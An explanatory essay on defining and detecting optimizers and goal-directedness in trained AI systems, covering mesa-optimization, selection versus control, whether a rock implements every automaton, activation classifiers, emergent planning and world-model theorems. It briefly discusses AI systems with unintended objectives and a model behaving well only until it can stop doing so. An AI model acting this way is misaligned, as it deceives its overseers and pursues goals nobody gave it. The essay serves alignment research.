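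Taken literally, the definition also includes a spreadsheet function that finds the largest number in a list, since the function goes through the options and keeps the one that scores highest. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. That condition would exclude the spreadsheet function, but it is not part of their definition.

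### Optimizers that don't search

The definition may also exclude people. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers because our brains run goal-directed optimization algorithms. A critic objected that presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective function that we try to maximize. People compare options when choosing a house, but much of what they do toward a goal involves no obvious comparison. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

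The same critic gave the example of a small network that collects keys to open chests. It does no search, but learns to go to the nearest key. It behaves as if collecting keys were its goal, even where more keys are of no use. The maze agent that goes to red objects could work this way too. Filan's engineer would then test it for search, find none, and deploy a controller that still goes to the wrong things. The critic suggested worrying instead about "malign generalization", in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended objective doesn't.

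Go networks that propose moves directly also fail the definition, as does the program that minimizes a function by algebra. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say their main worry is a system that pursues a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

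How much this matters depends on the internal structure of future AI systems. One commenter expected that systems that succeed mainly through size and computing power would represent objectives about as loosely as people do, while systems that engineers assemble from parts with particular roles would represent them more explicitly.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example, thinks the word "optimizer" covers two different things. In *Selection vs Control*, he describes *selection* as a process that tries options, gets feedback on each, and eventually outputs one. Only the final choice matters, so bad options along the way do no harm. *Control* means steering a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, so each turn affects whether it hits its target.

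Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection, but it covers control only when the controller contains a search. Demski's examples show how much the definition excludes.

| System | Corrects for what it senses | Represents its target explicitly | Searches among options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plant | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
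| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target. But if it calculates its course from a formula, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A chess program is a controller, because it has to play each game well, but it chooses its moves by searching. Demski thinks systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the point where they choose actions by searching.

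We also have to measure the two categories differently. In selection, the options and the scoring are explicit, so we can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. A controller takes only one path, so we have to decide what else it could have done. This is also why a rock's score depends on how many moves we give it. Demski suggests that someone might still invent a measure of "control power" that ranks bottle caps very low and thermostats high.

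Demski hasn't found an exact boundary between selection and control. Selection usually gets better feedback than control, but not always. A search through chess moves has to estimate how good each move is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another possibility is that only the end result matters in selection, while each step matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this, because it never produces a final result. Demski also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system, since we can usefully view a chess program as either.

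An engineer's choice depends on which danger they are worried about. Demski notes that a controller without internal search could be severely misaligned, but wouldn't plan to behave well only until it was in a position to stop. If that kind of deception is the main worry, testing for internal search makes sense. An engineer who worries about red objects also needs to detect controllers.

### Whether a rock runs every program

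A test of internal workings requires there to be a fact about which program a system runs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain kind. If he is right, a rock runs a search program and would still count as an optimizer under this test.

These programs are *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument with an automaton that alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state is always changing slightly, so it is in a different state in each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. We can call these states s₁ to s₇, then let A stand for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton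 requires. Like an after-the-fact goal, this interpretation works only because we chose it to match what had already happened.

Chalmers replies that running a program also requires the right *counterfactuals*, facts about what would happen in other circumstances. Whenever the system is in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it must go on to a state that counts as B. A slight change in the rock's surroundings at 12:03 could have put it in a state we never assigned to either letter. The system must also follow the parts of the rule that never came up, so if the automaton would go from C to D, there must be a physical state for C that would lead to one for D.

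This excludes Putnam's rock, but Chalmers shows that the requirement is easy to meet for automata without inputs. A system needs only a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. We interpret the clock's ticks as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1 and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2, so every transition in the rule happens reliably.

Adding inputs makes the requirement harder to meet, because the next state has to depend on the input, and a clock advances the same way whatever the input is. But a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also counts as running the second one's program.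 By the same reasoning, a go network that doesn't search would count as running any search program that picks the same moves. The mechanistic definition would then depend almost entirely on behavior.

Chalmers therefore requires the program's state to have separate parts, each corresponding to a different region of the physical system. Whatever combination of states the regions are in, they must affect one another as the program specifies. A simple search program keeps track of the current option, its score and the best score so far. To show that a network runs this program, we would have to find a separate part of the network for each of these, and show that changing the part that holds the best score changes which options the network keeps.

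This condition still allows some false cases, but they are enormous. Each part would have to record the previous state of every part, so a system with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a better definition should exclude these systems too, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

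In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited time every open system goes through the same series of states as a given automaton running its program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and Chalmers had already agreed that Putnam's rock can match the states of a single run. One run isn't enough here, because the engineer needs to know what the controller would do in mazes it hasn't encountered.

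The problem has returned in research on neural networks. Researchers often explain a network by *causal abstraction*, finding a map from the network's internal activity to the steps of a simpler algorithm. They test the map by changing the activity and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts, so the method already includes counterfactuals. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. An engineer who reports finding search in a controller should therefore also report what kinds of map the method allowed.

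### Classifiers for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness from a language model's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes text. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B on math problems. One version received feedback on every word or word fragment in a solution, and another received feedback on only one, chosen at random. They treated the second version as more goal-directed, by analogy with an agent that gets a reward in only a few states and so has to look further ahead.

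They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations and tested it on models trained on a different set of math problems. It rated models with feedback on one fragment as the most goal-directed, models with feedback on ten as less so, and models with feedback on all of them as the least. Its training data included no models from the middle group, so it must have learned something more general than how to recognize its training examples. But it may have learned only to recognize sparse feedback. The experiment doesn't show that sparse feedback gave the models goals, and the classifier's rating doesn't identify a model's goal.

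Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can work at all. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a classifier that recognizes one may miss the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without having any internal representation of cheese.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations rather than raw weights. Reordering the units in a network changes its list of weights without changing what it does, which may partly explain why the classifiers failed. It's also questionable whether the tasks count as goals, since they consisted of sorting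 points into groups.

### A necessary condition

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* looks for something more basic than a goal and divides systems into three classes.

- **Class I** systems react to the current input and have no memory. A simple on/off thermostat is an example.
- **Class II** systems have a memory but process information by a fixed rule. One example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it.
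- **Class III** systems change their own rule in response to what they have done. In symbols, the output is R_t = T_t(I_t), where I_t is the input, and the next rule, T_{t+1}, depends on both T_t and R_t.

The paper proposes that a system must be Class III to be an agent, but doesn't claim that every Class III system is one. This condition excludes rocks, bottle caps and thermostats. It admits a memristor that gradually adjusts its own sensitivity, which is acceptable because meeting a necessary condition doesn't make the memristor an agent.

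But the line between the last two classes is hard to draw. The adjustable memristor's sensitivity changes according to a fixed equation, so we could call the sensitivity part of its memory and put the device in Class II. The paper also puts recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in Class III, but such a network seems to follow a fixed rule too when its weights are frozen. The same ambiguity arose over whether a language model changes its policy when it responds to something earlier in the prompt.

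The condition could also miss dangerous systems if it were used as a safety check. A maze controller without any memory can still go to red objects, but the engineer would wrongly conclude that it had no goal to worry about.

### Planning inside trained networks

The Sokoban agent is still one of the best examples of search in a network that nobody built to search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked for concepts that a planner would need, followed how plans formed, and then changed the plans to check that the agent's behavior changed too. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before moving, as we would expect if it uses the extra time to search.

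Language models are harder to study, and researchers can easily mistake predictable output for planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. We could predict its future outputs from its internal activity, but it isn't planning. The paper counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word or concept, and that representation causes it to produce both the word or concept and a suitable lead-up.

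Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models for planning, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", a model must first output "an". All the models usually produced "a" where it was correct, but only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an". Hanna and Ameisen found features that represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed to produce it. These changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models tend to produce anyway.

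The models planned much less when they wrote rhyming couplets. The larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time, and models often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both. Given a line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line about hunger that led up to that word.

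*Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes internal states that contain information about a future output from those that affect what the model writes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers decoded a rough map and multi-step plans from a language model as it moved through a grid, and its actions were broadly consistent with them. This evidence is less conclusive by that standard, because decoding a plan doesn't show that the model uses it.

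Even the "accountant" result doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The model represents a target and adjusts its next word to fit. But the experiment doesn't show that the model compared "accountant" with other options, so the process looks more like control than selection.

A model's written reasoning can't settle the matter either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning to play on a three-by-three board of X's and O's. In one case, a model wrote a plan to force a win and chose an optimal move, but the plan relied on the opponent playing on a square that was already taken. Under the ordinary rules of tic-tac-toe, playing either free square would have lost, so any move was optimal. In another case, the model wrote that the board had two O's and one empty square, when it had one O and six empty squares, and still chose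 an optimal move. The paper concludes that the evidence fits the models using patterns in the prompt better than it fits a real internal search.

### From competence to a world model

If some kinds of behavior were impossible without a particular internal structure, we could infer that structure from behavioral tests. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 is a well-known attempt to show this. According to a popular summary, anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't act at random. The controller's "model" could be a rule that gives the same action in every state, so even a switch stuck in the off position could have one.

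Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. A *world model* here means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change. Goals can have up to n steps, and for each goal the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. We can then work out every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

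√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, suppose a mouse on an icy floor moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75. If the mouse can handle goals with up to 101 steps and does at least 90% as well as possible on them, we can recover that probability to within about 0.065.

In the proof, we offer the agent a choice between two goals. For example, we might ask the mouse to step right from the same square 40 times, aiming for either at most five slips or more than five. The mouse signals its choice with its first move. A competent mouse will choose more than five, since it can expect about ten slips. We then raise the threshold from five until the mouse switches to the other goal. If it switches at around ten, we can infer that it slips about a quarter of the time.

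The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices carry no information about these probabilities. But their method still worked fairly well when its assumptions didn't hold. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

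*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. It also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

This result links behavior to internal structure, but it doesn't show that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions without comparing any options.

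The theorem also assumes that we can give the agent different goals and know what they are. The engineer can't do this with a maze controller that has a single built-in tendency to go to red objects. A language model agent that accepts almost any instruction fits the assumption better. If it succeeds at enough long tasks in a suitable environment, the engineer can infer that its policy encodes how that environment works, but can't infer whether it also has a goal that nobody gave it.
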